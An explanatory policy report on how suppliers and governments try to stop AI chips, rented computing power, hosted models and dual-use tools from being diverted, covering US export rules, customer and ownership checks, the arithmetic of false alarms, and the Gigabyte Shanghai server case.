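# Preventing the diversion of AI chips, rented computing power, model access and dual-use tools

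## What diversion is and why suppliers find it hard to see

Diversion occurs when a good or service reaches a user, or is put to a use, other than the one for which a company supplied it or a government licensed it. Four groups of suppliers in AI and related fields face this risk: companies that sell AI chips, companies that rent out computing power, developers that let customers query a model over the internet, and makers of specialised tools such as spyware and synthetic DNA. Suppliers and their governments try to prevent diversion with customer checks, export licences, tracking after sale, tiered access, monitoring of use and penalties. All of these measures are harder to apply because the supplier often cannot see who finally uses what it sold.

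One fairly typical case involved Gigabyte Technology, a Taiwanese company that assembles Nvidia's chips into servers. In late 2025 it shipped a server system to a customer in Malaysia. On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that the system, with 72 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, was in a data centre in Shanghai. US rules restrict the export of those chips to China. Three days later, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, Gigabyte matched the serial numbers to its Malaysian shipments and said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai.

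Gigabyte says it followed the rules. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports the company's statement that it held every export permit it needed and had signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations. Gigabyte also says it told customers not to rent the computing power to Chinese-backed entities. It has not named the buyer or established whether the buyer broke its agreement. But Gigabyte made its announcement about a year after the shipment, following a news report, and believes it sent the same customer further small shipments in the meantime.

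### The terms

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces controls on dual-use exports. Its rules define dual-use items as those with both commercial and military or proliferation applications, where proliferation means the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. AI chips easily meet this definition, because they run ordinary commercial software and, as BIS argues in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), China uses them for military planning, autonomous military systems and weapons design calculations. In this report, "dual-use" means having both legitimate civilian uses and military or seriously harmful ones. This slightly wider definition is needed to cover the other goods, because their misuse may not involve an army or a weapons programme, as when a criminal uses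 a chatbot to write malicious code.

The end user is the party that finally uses the good. BIS's licence application instructions distinguish the end user from the purchaser, who makes the deal; the intermediate consignee, who takes possession only to deliver the goods; and the ultimate consignee, the party abroad that receives them. One company may fill several of these roles, but a forwarding agent can never count as the end user.

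The end use is what the end user does with the good. The export-control page of UA Little Rock, a US university, describes it as an account of how the ultimate consignee intends to use the goods, so the seller receives only a statement of intention. Project Ploughshares' *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle* criticizes the common practice of using "end use" and "end user" interchangeably. The distinction matters in practice because an approved buyer can turn to a forbidden use, and a forbidden buyer can do something harmless.

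An intermediary is anyone between the supplier and the end user, including distributors, resellers, brokers, cloud companies and front companies set up to hide someone else. The term is broader than BIS's "intermediate consignee", which means an agent who delivers goods for another party and so excludes a reseller that buys on its own account.

Diversion has no universally agreed definition, as the United Nations (2020) acknowledged in a paper on ammunition. The paper's working definition is movement from the legal to the illicit realm, to an unauthorised end user or for an unlawful end use. This movement may be physical or only administrative. *Diversion Analysis Framework* (Malaret Baldo, Martinez Miralles and colleagues, 2023), a brief on the Arms Trade Treaty, covers the misappropriation of weapons as well as their rerouting. One of its worked cases concerns arms that reached the armed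 group Boko Haram from stockpiles.

For AI goods, a narrower sense that excludes theft is more useful. If the Malaysian buyer resold the Shanghai server, that was diversion. If somebody stole it from the buyer's warehouse, that was not diversion in this sense, because nobody supplied it willingly, and better locks would have helped but questioning the buyer more carefully would not. Renting the server to a forbidden company in Shanghai would also have been diversion, even if the server had stayed in Malaysia. BIS's guidance similarly describes a transfer within a country as a change in end use or end user, so a server can be transferred without being moved.

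Diversion differs from misuse by the declared customer, in which the good stays where the supplier sent it and the customer named on the contract does the harm. The supplier already knows who that customer is, so preventing misuse depends on judging and watching the customer, whereas preventing diversion is mostly a matter of finding out who has the good. The distinction is not always clear, since a customer that drops the use named on its licence for another has changed the end use and may need a new authorisation.

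### Why the supplier knows so little

Economists call the underlying difficulty a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, depends on another, the agent, to act on its behalf, but the agent knows more about what is going on and has interests of its own. For example, a landlord living abroad might use a letting agent who earns a fee for each signed lease. Only the agent meets the tenants, and the agent keeps the fee even if they wreck the flat or sublet it to people the landlord would have refused.

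Chip sales involve a chain of such relationships. A government relies on the chip company to turn away dangerous buyers, the chip company relies on a server maker, the server maker on a distributor, and the distributor on a data centre that may have tenants of its own. At each step, the party nearer the end user knows more about that user, earns money when the deal goes through and bears little of the harm if the chips end up in a weapons laboratory.

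Each intermediary between a supplier and the end user makes the supplier's information less reliable. Suppose each of three intermediaries describes the next buyer accurately nine times out of ten, independently of the others. The supplier's picture of the end user is then right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). This is probably an overestimate, because a buyer with something to hide will look for the intermediaries that ask the fewest questions.

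Intermediaries can also have legitimate reasons for not naming their customers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023) describes a foreign distributor that refuses, for competitive reasons, to tell the American seller who its customers are. A distributor that names its customers risks losing them to the seller. The Bureau advises the seller to ask anyway, because asking shows due diligence, but warns that the distributor may not answer. If it doesn't, the seller lists the distributor as the ultimate consignee and marks it as a reseller. This advice covers export filings and doesn't authorise the shipment itself. If a shipment needs a licence, the consignee must be the one the licence names or allows. For other shipments, the official record can end at the distributor.

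BIS's 2025 guidance indicates what chip sellers may be unable to find out about their buyers. It lists red flags, which are signs of possible diversion that a supplier must resolve before going ahead. They include an unknown installation address, a customer that will not disclose where its ultimate parent company is headquartered, a reported end user whose address is a virtual office, a data centre that cannot confirm it has the electricity and cooling to run the servers it has ordered, and a cloud company that cannot say whether its own users are headquartered in China. These are basic facts, and an honest buyer could supply most of them quickly.

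So why would a seller go ahead without them? Consider one that cares only about profit. It earns a margin *m* on the sale. With probability *q* the goods go astray, with probability *d* someone notices and traces them back, and the seller then loses *L* in fines and lost business. Refusing the sale pays only if

*q* × *d* × *L* > *m*.

With a margin of $1 million, a 10% chance of diversion and a 20% chance of discovery (invented figures), *L* has to exceed $50 million before refusing the sale makes commercial sense. The formula leaves out the harm to everyone else. If penalties also depend on what the seller knew, the seller can lower its expected penalty by not finding out. BIS evidently worries about this, since its guidance forbids exporters to "self-blind" to avoid licence requirements.

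The model also oversimplifies by treating the seller as a single decision-maker. The defendants in a US case over servers diverted to China include a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* describes an indictment alleging that a contractor helped stage dummy servers for a government inspector. The contractor has pleaded guilty, and the company itself is not a defendant.

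One way to repair the incentive is to penalise suppliers for not knowing how their products are used. The United States did this for data centres in a rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips in someone else's data centre over a network, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that a supplier is now presumed to know of a prohibited use if a data-centre customer will not provide information about its own customers. The supplier may therefore lose the sale, whereas the seller in the Census Bureau's example only has to tick a box when its distributor will not disclose such information.

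### Four kinds of goods

How much a supplier can do about diversion depends on what it sells. Chips, rented computing power, hosted models (which customers query but which stay on the developer's machines) and specialised tools differ on four practical questions.

| | Can others copy it? | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Can the supplier observe its use? | How many suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
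| AI chips | No, short of building an advanced chip industry | Hardly, though it can stop further shipments | Very little after delivery | Few designers of leading chips; many server makers and resellers |
| Rented computing power | Not the capacity, but customers keep what they make with it | Yes, by closing the account | Partly: who pays, how much, for how long | Many, in many countries |
| Hosted models | Not directly, but outputs can help train an imitation | Yes, at once | Yes, though the user's purpose stays hidden | Few at the frontier; many less capable substitutes |
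| Specialised tools | Software easily; DNA with ordinary laboratory methods | Only if the tool depends on the vendor's servers | Varies; often only at the moment of ordering | Varies by tool |

Chips are the easiest to count and the hardest to get back. They come from few original sources and can't be copied, but after delivery the supplier has little more than a serial number and the buyer's promise. Hosted models are nearly the reverse. The developer can read what customers type and cut them off within seconds, but a customer can open another account under another name, or train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The developer has this control only while it keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to itself. Once it publishes them, as with open-weight models, anyone can copy the model, and it can't be withdrawn.

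Rented computing power is neither clearly a good nor clearly a service, and for years US law treated it as outside the export rules. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy a chip might therefore rent the same chip in a third country, which WilmerHale calls a less settled area of the law. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it said the purpose was to close that route.

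### Three moments for a control to act

Controls can apply before supply, during use or after a breach. Before supply, a company can check its customer, demand a signed statement of the end use and apply for a licence. During use, the company or an inspector can visit the data centre, confirm where the chips are or monitor the traffic on an account. After a breach, the remaining options are to cut the customer off, impose penalties and warn other suppliers. BIS can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which bars others from sending that company controlled goods without a licence, and says it may do so even if the company has broken no rule.

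Nearly everything Gigabyte has described in the Shanghai case, including the permits, the assurances and the ban on resale, happened before supply. All it can do now is stop selling to the Malaysian customer, which does nothing about the 72 chips already in Shanghai. The Malaysian government was not much better placed. The Rakyat Post reports that the government admits to having no specific law against physically re-exporting such chips, and that its trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose who its Malaysian buyers are.

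This emphasis on the moment before supply comes partly from older export controls. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Its members worked from common lists, and each could block another's request to export a listed item. CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, also keeps common lists of arms and dual-use goods, but no member has a veto and each decides on licences under its own law. Both systems developed around physical goods that cross borders. Banks' checks on their customers, which developed separately to fight money laundering, are closer to what a cloud company or model developer needs because they continue for as long as the customer relationship does.

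### Whether supply is the right place to intervene

People who favour these controls point out that dangerous uses are scattered and easy to hide, while some of the inputs come from a handful of companies. No government can inspect every weapons programme or criminal group that might want a powerful AI model, but it can write rules for a few chip designers. Even imperfect controls help if they make a dangerous project slower, smaller or more expensive. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the US House committee on China, welcomed the November rule, saying that it closed loopholes China had exploited for years.

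Critics reply that the burden falls mainly on people who have done nothing wrong, and that determined buyers go elsewhere. There is already some evidence of the burden on legitimate buyers. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for qualifying recipients with US headquarters. Nvidia then reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, which holds up hospitals and universities along with any front companies. The claim that determined buyers go elsewhere is harder to test. Critics argue that, in the long run, every refused customer is a potential first customer for a rival supplier outside the controls, so restrictions slowly destroy the concentration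 of supply they depend on. China's Foreign Ministry objects on more political grounds, saying that Washington is overstretching the idea of national security and interfering in China's trade with other countries.

The case for control at the point of supply depends largely on the last column of the table. It is strong where there are few sources and the substitutes are clearly worse, as with the most advanced chips, because a buyer who is turned away is then at a real disadvantage. It is much weaker for a hosted model when an open-weight model will do the same job. Even for chips, the concentration is among designers, at the top of the supply chain. Diversion happens further down, among the many resellers and data centres, where the designer sees least.

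The size of the problem is also uncertain, so it is hard to say how much burden on lawful buyers would be proportionate. A successful diversion does not show up in the supplier's records. The documents that linked the server to Shanghai were financing papers, not records created under export controls.

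## Checking who the customer is and who owns it

A supplier's earliest chance to prevent diversion comes before the sale, when it can still ask questions and refuse. Most of the procedure comes from banking. Governments require banks to establish who their customers are, so that criminals cannot move money under false names. Nearly every country has agreed to follow the anti-money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body. Exporters have adopted much of the banks' method, along with its name, know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Some AI developers and makers of synthetic DNA have also adopted it, with changes.

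### The steps of a check

| Step | Evidence the supplier collects | Decision it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Registry entry, certificate of incorporation, certified copies of directors' passports, a search of government lists | Whether the party exists and the law allows a sale to it |
| Find the beneficial owner | Share registers, ownership charts, owners' identity documents | Which people stand behind the company, and whether any of them is off limits |
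| Ask the purpose | Business description, expected volumes, installation address | Whether the order makes sense for this customer |
| Assign a risk level | All of the above, plus the country and the sensitivity of the product | How deep the checks go and who has to approve the sale |
| Watch for changes | New owners, directors or addresses; unusual orders or payments | Whether to carry on, repeat the check or suspend supply |
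| Keep records | Copies of the documents and the reasons for each decision | None at the time, but an investigator can later reconstruct the others |
| Report suspicion | Activity the customer cannot explain | Whether to tell the authorities and end the relationship |

A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever name is on the papers. Bank rules commonly count anyone with 25% or more of the shares, and anyone who controls the company by other means. The customer usually draws up the ownership chart, and the bank compares it with public registers where these exist.

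Much of a check's value comes from comparing the answers with one another. Suppose an eight-month-old trading company orders $50 million of servers. The registry confirms that it exists, the directors' passports are genuine and no government list contains the owner's name. But the data centre whose address the company gives has only enough electricity for a tenth of the machines. The order is too large for that site and surprising for such a new company. The supplier should ask where the other machines are going and who is paying for them, and hold the shipment until it has a good answer.

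Banks can keep comparing these answers with the payments they see every day, whereas a chip seller may hear nothing until the next order.

Even so, the steps that call for judgement seem to work badly in banks. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, describe how they formed shell companies, which have no staff or business of their own, and asked all the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, while others looked innocuous. A bank that followed the rules would have treated the two groups differently. Nielson (2021) reports that the banks were "remarkably insensitive to risk", and attributes this to staff using standard scripts for every applicant.

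The number of suspicious activity reports a bank files depends partly on its own finances. Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) used the shale gas boom as a natural experiment, comparing banks by how much shale growth they experienced in unrelated states. Banks with more of it filed fewer reports. Shale growth elsewhere presumably didn't make local customers more honest, so the difference probably lies in the banks' incentives. If exporters behave similarly, the number of red flags a seller records will depend as much on its sales targets as on its customers.

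### Why most alarms are false

Diverters are probably rare among customers, which makes them hard to find even with a good check. Suppose a supplier has 100,000 customers, of whom 50 are diverters, and its check flags 90% of diverters and 2% of everyone else. The check flags 45 diverters and 1,999 lawful customers (2% of 99,950), so about 2% of the flagged customers are diverters. If the supplier refused everyone it flagged, it would turn away about 44 lawful customers for each diverter it stopped, and five diverters would still get through.

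In general, if *b* is the share of diverters among all customers, *s* the share of diverters that the check flags and *f* the share of lawful customers that it flags, then the share of flagged customers who are diverters is

*b* × *s* / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

When *b* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *s*. The invented figures below compare some possible improvements. The last row includes a second, slower review of flagged customers only, which confirms 90% of the diverters among them and clears 95% of the lawful ones.

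| Check | Diverters flagged | Lawful customers flagged | Diverters as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original check | 45 | 1,999 | 2% |
| Perfect detection, same false-alarm rate | 50 | 1,999 | 2% |
| False-alarm rate cut from 2% to 0.2% | 45 | 200 | 18% |
| Original check, then a second review | about 41 | about 100 | 29% |

If a second review takes five hours per customer, reviewing the flagged customers takes about 10,000 hours, or the work of roughly six full-time staff. Reviewing all 100,000 customers this way would take half a million hours. A crude first check can therefore be useful even though nearly all its alarms are false, as long as a flag leads to further questions rather than a refusal. Even after the second review, about 100 of the 141 customers the supplier refuses are innocent, and nine or ten of the 50 diverters have passed.

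This is also optimistic, because it treats the second review as independent of the first check. If both rely on the same company papers, they are likely to make the same mistakes, such as passing a diverter with good forgeries or failing an honest firm with an odd ownership structure. The second review needs new evidence, such as from a site visit or a call to the utility that supplies the data centre.

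Suppliers can also reduce the share of false alarms by focusing on groups where diverters are more common. Suppose 40 of the 50 diverters are among the 2,000 customers who order the most powerful chips in bulk. Applied to that group alone, the original check flags 36 diverters and 39 lawful customers, so nearly half of its alarms are correct. This is the main argument for risk tiers, in which most customers face a light check and a few face a thorough one. However, the ten diverters in the larger group then receive very little scrutiny.

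### Asking for an untraceable company

All these calculations assumed that a check catches 90% of diverters. It is doubtful that checks of company papers can come close to that rate. The best evidence comes from a large field experiment. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for clients. Under international standards, these firms should demand certified identity documents so that the authorities can trace each company to a real person.

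The researchers used false identities to send 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 181 countries, in two or three rounds. Every email asked for a confidential company, but other details varied. In the baseline version, the customer came from a small, wealthy country with little corruption. Other versions mentioned international law or legal penalties, offered to pay extra, or changed the customer to, for example, a US citizen or a government procurement official from a country prone to corruption. The researchers assigned the versions to firms at random, so differences in the replies can be attributed to the wording.

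IFC Review's *Global Shell Games* gives the main result. Of the replies received, 48% did not ask for certified identity documents, and 22% did not ask for any identity documents at all. The researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers that a given kind of customer must approach before one offers a company without the required documents. The pooled figures give a rough idea of how low this number can be. If replies were independent draws, a customer would need about two of them to find a firm that skips certified documents, and four or five to find one that wants no documents. (The true count of approaches is higher, since many emails went unanswered.)

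Firms in tax havens complied with the rules most often, followed by firms in developing countries and then firms in rich ones. Griffith University's *New rules fail to clean out dirty money* (2012) lists Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States as laxer than the Cayman Islands and Jersey. *Anonymous shell companies*, a related journal article by Allred, Findley and colleagues covering 1,639 firms, also found significantly less compliance in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, than in developing countries. A certificate of incorporation from a respectable country is therefore not a good reason for a supplier to relax its checks.

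Reminding firms of international law had no significant effect on compliance, and offering a premium lowered it. Attributing the rules to the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, reduced violations, perhaps because firms believed that it might act. Fewer firms replied to the email from the procurement official, and those that did were less likely to ask for proper documents. Findley and colleagues suspect that law-abiding firms quietly dropped out, so the firms still willing to deal with a suspicious customer were the less scrupulous ones.

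There are some reasons for caution about these figures. The university announced the results in 2012, and practice may have changed since. The shares count replies, so they leave out firms that ignored the email, some of which may have done so because it looked suspicious. An offer by email isn't a finished company either, and a few firms might have asked for a passport later on. I doubt

 that this changes the picture much, though, because a diverter needs only one willing firm.

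Company papers therefore show a chip seller that a company exists, but very little about who is behind it. A bank account in the company's name adds less assurance than a seller might hope, given how banks responded to the same researchers. A seller learns more from evidence that is hard to fake, such as years of trading, a working data centre, or staff who can discuss the machines they are buying.

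Shell companies are common in large-scale corruption, but this doesn't mean that most shell companies are criminal. Sharman, in a blog post also titled *Global Shell Games*, cites a 2011 review in which 150 of 213 cases of large-scale corruption involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts. A supplier needs to know what share of shell companies are corrupt, which is probably far smaller, since businesses routinely use them for joint ventures and for holding assets.

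### Ownership through a chain of companies

Even when a customer's documents are accurate, a supplier has to decide how much ownership by a forbidden party makes the customer forbidden too. For years, BIS applied Entity List restrictions to a listed company and its branches in the same country, but not to a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed that subsidiary as well. A listed company could therefore order through a newly registered subsidiary, and BIS had to keep adding names.

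BIS tried to end this with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. The rule extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed parties own a combined 50% or more, directly or indirectly (Federal Register, 2025). BIS took the threshold from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs financial sanctions.

BIS illustrates the rule with a chain of four companies. A and B are on the Entity List, while C and D are not.

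- A owns 35% of C and B owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so the restrictions reach C. If A and B face different restrictions, the stricter set applies.
- C owns 50% of D. Because C is now a restricted company, the restrictions reach D as well.

Each company in the chain passes on its full restricted status to the next, so the rule does not multiply the percentages along the chain. A and B together have an economic interest of 25% in D (0.5 × 0.5). If D owned half of another company, E, their interest in E would be 12.5%, but the restrictions would still apply to E.

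A small sale of shares can also break the chain. If B sells one percentage point of C to an unlisted buyer, listed parties own only 49% of C, so the rule no longer covers C, D or E. This would be true even if C owned all of D and D owned all of E, which would give A and B a combined economic interest of 49% in each of the three companies.

While the rule applies, exporters must find out who owns their customers. They are strictly liable, so they can be penalised even if they did not know who the owners were. An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer, but cannot work out how much, must resolve the question, obtain a licence or find an exception that applies. BIS calls this situation Red Flag 29.

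The rule is not in force in December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025, six weeks after it began, until 9 November 2026. On 9 November 2026, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* reports that the rule will return on that date unless BIS acts again. The suspension has more to do with trade than with diversion. The United States agreed to it in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, and the new date matches the end of the two countries' trade truce.

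Lawyers do not seem to agree on what exporters must do while the rule is suspended. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 suspension notice, which covers the rule's amendments to the part of the regulations that contains Red Flag 29. Older duties to resolve signs of diversion remain, as does OFAC's separate 50% rule, so ignoring a customer's ownership would be unwise on either reading.

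### Control without majority ownership, and nominees

A 50% ownership threshold misses owners who control a company with a smaller stake. A listed party might hold 40% of the shares and have the right to appoint most of the directors. The Affiliates Rule would not automatically cover that company, because the rule is based only on ownership. BIS partly addresses this gap by treating a significant minority stake or shared directors as a red flag that calls for more investigation. Its review committee can also list a company by name at any level of ownership.

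BIS also invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower. A 25% threshold would catch many more cases of this kind. But exporters already screen for 50% under OFAC's rule, so they would need a second set of checks, and more lawful companies with a passive listed investor would need licences.

Ownership thresholds don't help much when the names on the share register are false. A nominee is someone who lends their name as owner or director while another person gives the orders. *Signatures for Sale*, a World Bank report (Nielson and Sharman, 2022), examines how nominee arrangements conceal the people who control shell companies.

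*Global Shell Games* opens with a case from December 2009, when Thai forces seized a cargo plane in Bangkok whose papers listed oil-drilling equipment. The plane held 35 tons of North Korean weapons bound for Iran. The company that had hired it had a single director, Lu Zhang, a 28-year-old who cooked at a Burger King in Auckland. A firm that set up companies had paid her $15 a time to sign documents, and she apparently knew nothing about the weapons. A New Zealand court convicted her of giving false addresses. When the book came out, nobody had identified the people behind the shipment.

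A supplier that checked this company would have found a real person with a real passport who was presumably not on any sanctions list. Asking about the purpose of the purchase would have been more useful than asking about identity, because a short-order cook would have struggled to explain why she needed a cargo plane. Asking where the money comes from also helps. A nominee who signs for $50 million of servers usually cannot pay for them, so the payment may lead to the real buyer.

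Partial concealment is somewhat easier to spot than full concealment, because an ownership chart contains no warning when nominees hold the entire stake. If a listed company openly holds 45% of a customer and a nominee holds another 10% for it, the papers understate the true stake, but the visible 45% is already a red flag.

### The burden on lawful customers and small suppliers

Ownership research is expensive, especially for small suppliers. BIS estimated that applying the Affiliates Rule to the Entity List would bring in 170 extra licence applications a year, but that figure leaves out the hours exporters spend establishing that they do not need a licence. BIS concedes that this takes longer than searching for a name, especially when the owner is a private company. Once the rule returns, the US government's free Consolidated Screening List will no longer include every restricted company.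 BIS points out that commercial vendors already analyse 50% ownership for OFAC purposes. A large chip company probably subscribes to such a service, while a small reseller may have relied on the free list.

Suppliers could share the cost of verification by using a specialist service that checks each customer once. But a nominee who fools the service gains access to every supplier that uses it, and a lawful customer whom it wrongly flags may lose access to them all. Paying someone else to check also does not free a supplier from liability. Shared services are most attractive where customers can see and correct their records, and where suppliers still ask about each order.

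Another objection is that suppliers will use nationality as a shortcut. US chip rules often depend on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, but a nervous sales department may simply avoid customers with the wrong passport or surname, since refusing a flagged customer is cheaper than investigating one. The shell-company experiment supports this worry. In one version of the email, the customer came from a country associated with terrorism and claimed to work for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. Firms answered this version less often. They broke the rules less often, but they also sent fewer of the proper replies that asked for documents, so an honest person with that background would have had fewer chances to prove they were legitimate. Firms were laxer with US citizens, asking them for proper identification less often than they asked the baseline customer.

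Risk tiers reduce this problem only if they depend on factors relevant to diversion, such as the size of the order or gaps in the ownership chart. A tier based on nationality would wrongly flag more lawful customers, and diverters would learn to hire a nominee of another nationality. Giving refused customers a reason and a way to appeal would also help. The Affiliates Rule has a similar process for companies, which can ask BIS to exclude them from the restrictions on their owners.

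Identity checks also create stores of sensitive data. Each supplier ends up with passport copies, home addresses and ownership charts, and an honest customer cannot easily tell which suppliers will keep this data safe. A breach harms the people whose data is stolen and may also help diverters, who can use the stolen passport copies to pass checks elsewhere. A shared service can reduce the number of copies by sending suppliers an answer, such as "no listed owner above 50%", instead of the documents. But the service's own database then becomes a more valuable target, and the service cannot simply delete the documents because an investigator may need them later.

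Exempting small users is the simplest way to protect privacy and small budgets. The remote-access rule of November 2026 partly does this. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country, the rule's data-centre licence requirement applies only above 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. Most individual researchers and small firms will never come near that limit. However, a large user could try to stay below it by splitting its demand among several shell companies. The supplier would need to know that these small customers share an owner to notice this, so it cannot exempt small customers from ownership checks entirely.

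## Licensing the export of AI chips

Customer checks leave the final decision with the seller. An export licensing requirement gives part of that decision to the government, which can refuse a sale that the seller would make or allow it with conditions. Officials may have intelligence that the seller lacks, but they otherwise depend on what the seller puts in its application.

### When a sale needs a licence

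Most dual-use goods leave the United States without a licence. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whether an export needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS gives each controlled item a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090.

The rules cover three kinds of movement:

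- An export sends the item out of the United States.
- A re-export sends it from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer changes the end user or end use within one foreign country.

If Gigabyte shipped its server from Taiwan, the shipment to Malaysia was a re-export. A resale to another Malaysian company would have been an in-country transfer. The shipment to Shanghai was a second re-export, which needed a licence.

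US law applies to a server built by a Taiwanese company because of the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made chip is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Almost every plant that can make advanced chips has such equipment. The chip remains subject to US law even when it is built into a foreign server (National Law Review, 2026).

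Whoever makes the export, re-export or transfer applies to BIS for a license, naming the parties, the quantity and the end use. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The reviewers start with a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or no presumption; BIS calls this last option case-by-case review. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out most of the standards now in force for advanced chips.

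| Destination | Starting point for the review |
|---|---|
| China and Macau, for chips no more powerful than roughly an Nvidia H200 | Case by case |
| Restricted countries, for all other advanced chips | Presumption of denial |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Case by case, with an exemption for US-headquartered recipients |
| United Arab Emirates | Presumption of approval, with an exemption for pre-approved parties |
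| Other countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, which raise national security or missile concerns | Presumption of approval |
| Everywhere else | No licence on account of the destination, though the buyer or the use may still require one |

### What counts as knowledge

A licence requirement based on destination applies whether or not the seller understood the rules. But many requirements based on the end user or end use apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of certain facts, as *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains. The Export Administration Regulations define "knowledge" broadly to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS can infer this awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

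An unresolved red flag can therefore count as knowledge. In the earlier example, a trading company's data centre lacked the electricity for its servers. If the buyer produces a construction contract and a utility agreement for a second site, the seller has probably resolved the red flag. If the buyer refuses to answer, BIS expects the seller to ask the agency for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. A seller that ships anyway has given investigators good evidence that it was aware of a high probability of diversion, even if they have no email mentioning the chips' real destination.

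A red flag isn't automatically proof, and sellers can reasonably disagree about when an answer is good enough. A convincing forgery may satisfy a careful seller, which then lacks knowledge even though the goods are diverted, so the knowledge standard works best against sellers that avoid asking questions.

### Measuring a chip's computing power

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP). The formula is

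TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*,

where *M* is the peak number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The 2 is there because each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Manufacturers normally count both already, so in practice one multiplies the advertised number of operations by the bit length. If the chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

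Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It performs half as many operations with 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. "Dense" means that the chip does every calculation. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for data with many zeros, where the chip can skip some calculations, but BIS does not use that figure.

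BIS's October 2023 rule set the main threshold at 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score of 15,832. Scores can also be added up across chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access sets a limit of 12 million, which equals the combined score of about 758 H100s. This fits the figure of about 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

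TPP does not measure memory speed. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its faster memory makes it better at many AI tasks. Buyers can also make up for the low TPP of weaker chips by combining many of them. BIS has added other limits to address these gaps, including one on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. But manufacturers can design a chip to fall just below any published limit. The first rules, in 2022, relied partly on how fast chips could exchange data, and Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower connections.

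### From China to the whole world and back

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first of these controls on 7 October 2022, requiring licences for advanced chips going to China. Some companies complained that they had too little time to prepare. BIS replied in its October 2023 update, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

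The 2023 update widened the definition of an advanced chip because BIS had learned that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good as controlled ones for training AI models. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the update also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop shipments passing through China's trading partners.

More important for diversion, the update introduced the headquarters test, which requires a seller to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in a restricted country or whose ultimate parent is. A Beijing company therefore cannot avoid the controls by having its Singapore subsidiary take delivery there. The test does not depend on the Entity List, so it applies even when BIS does not know of the parent.

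Some exporters apparently thought the test had lapsed in 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 in which BIS confirmed that the test had remained in force throughout. In November BIS added that the test had always covered sales made on behalf of such a company, for instance when that company is the real purchaser or rents more than half of a data centre's computing power. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS advises companies that read the rule more narrowly and broke it to report themselves. Those companies may feel that the rule changed after their sales.

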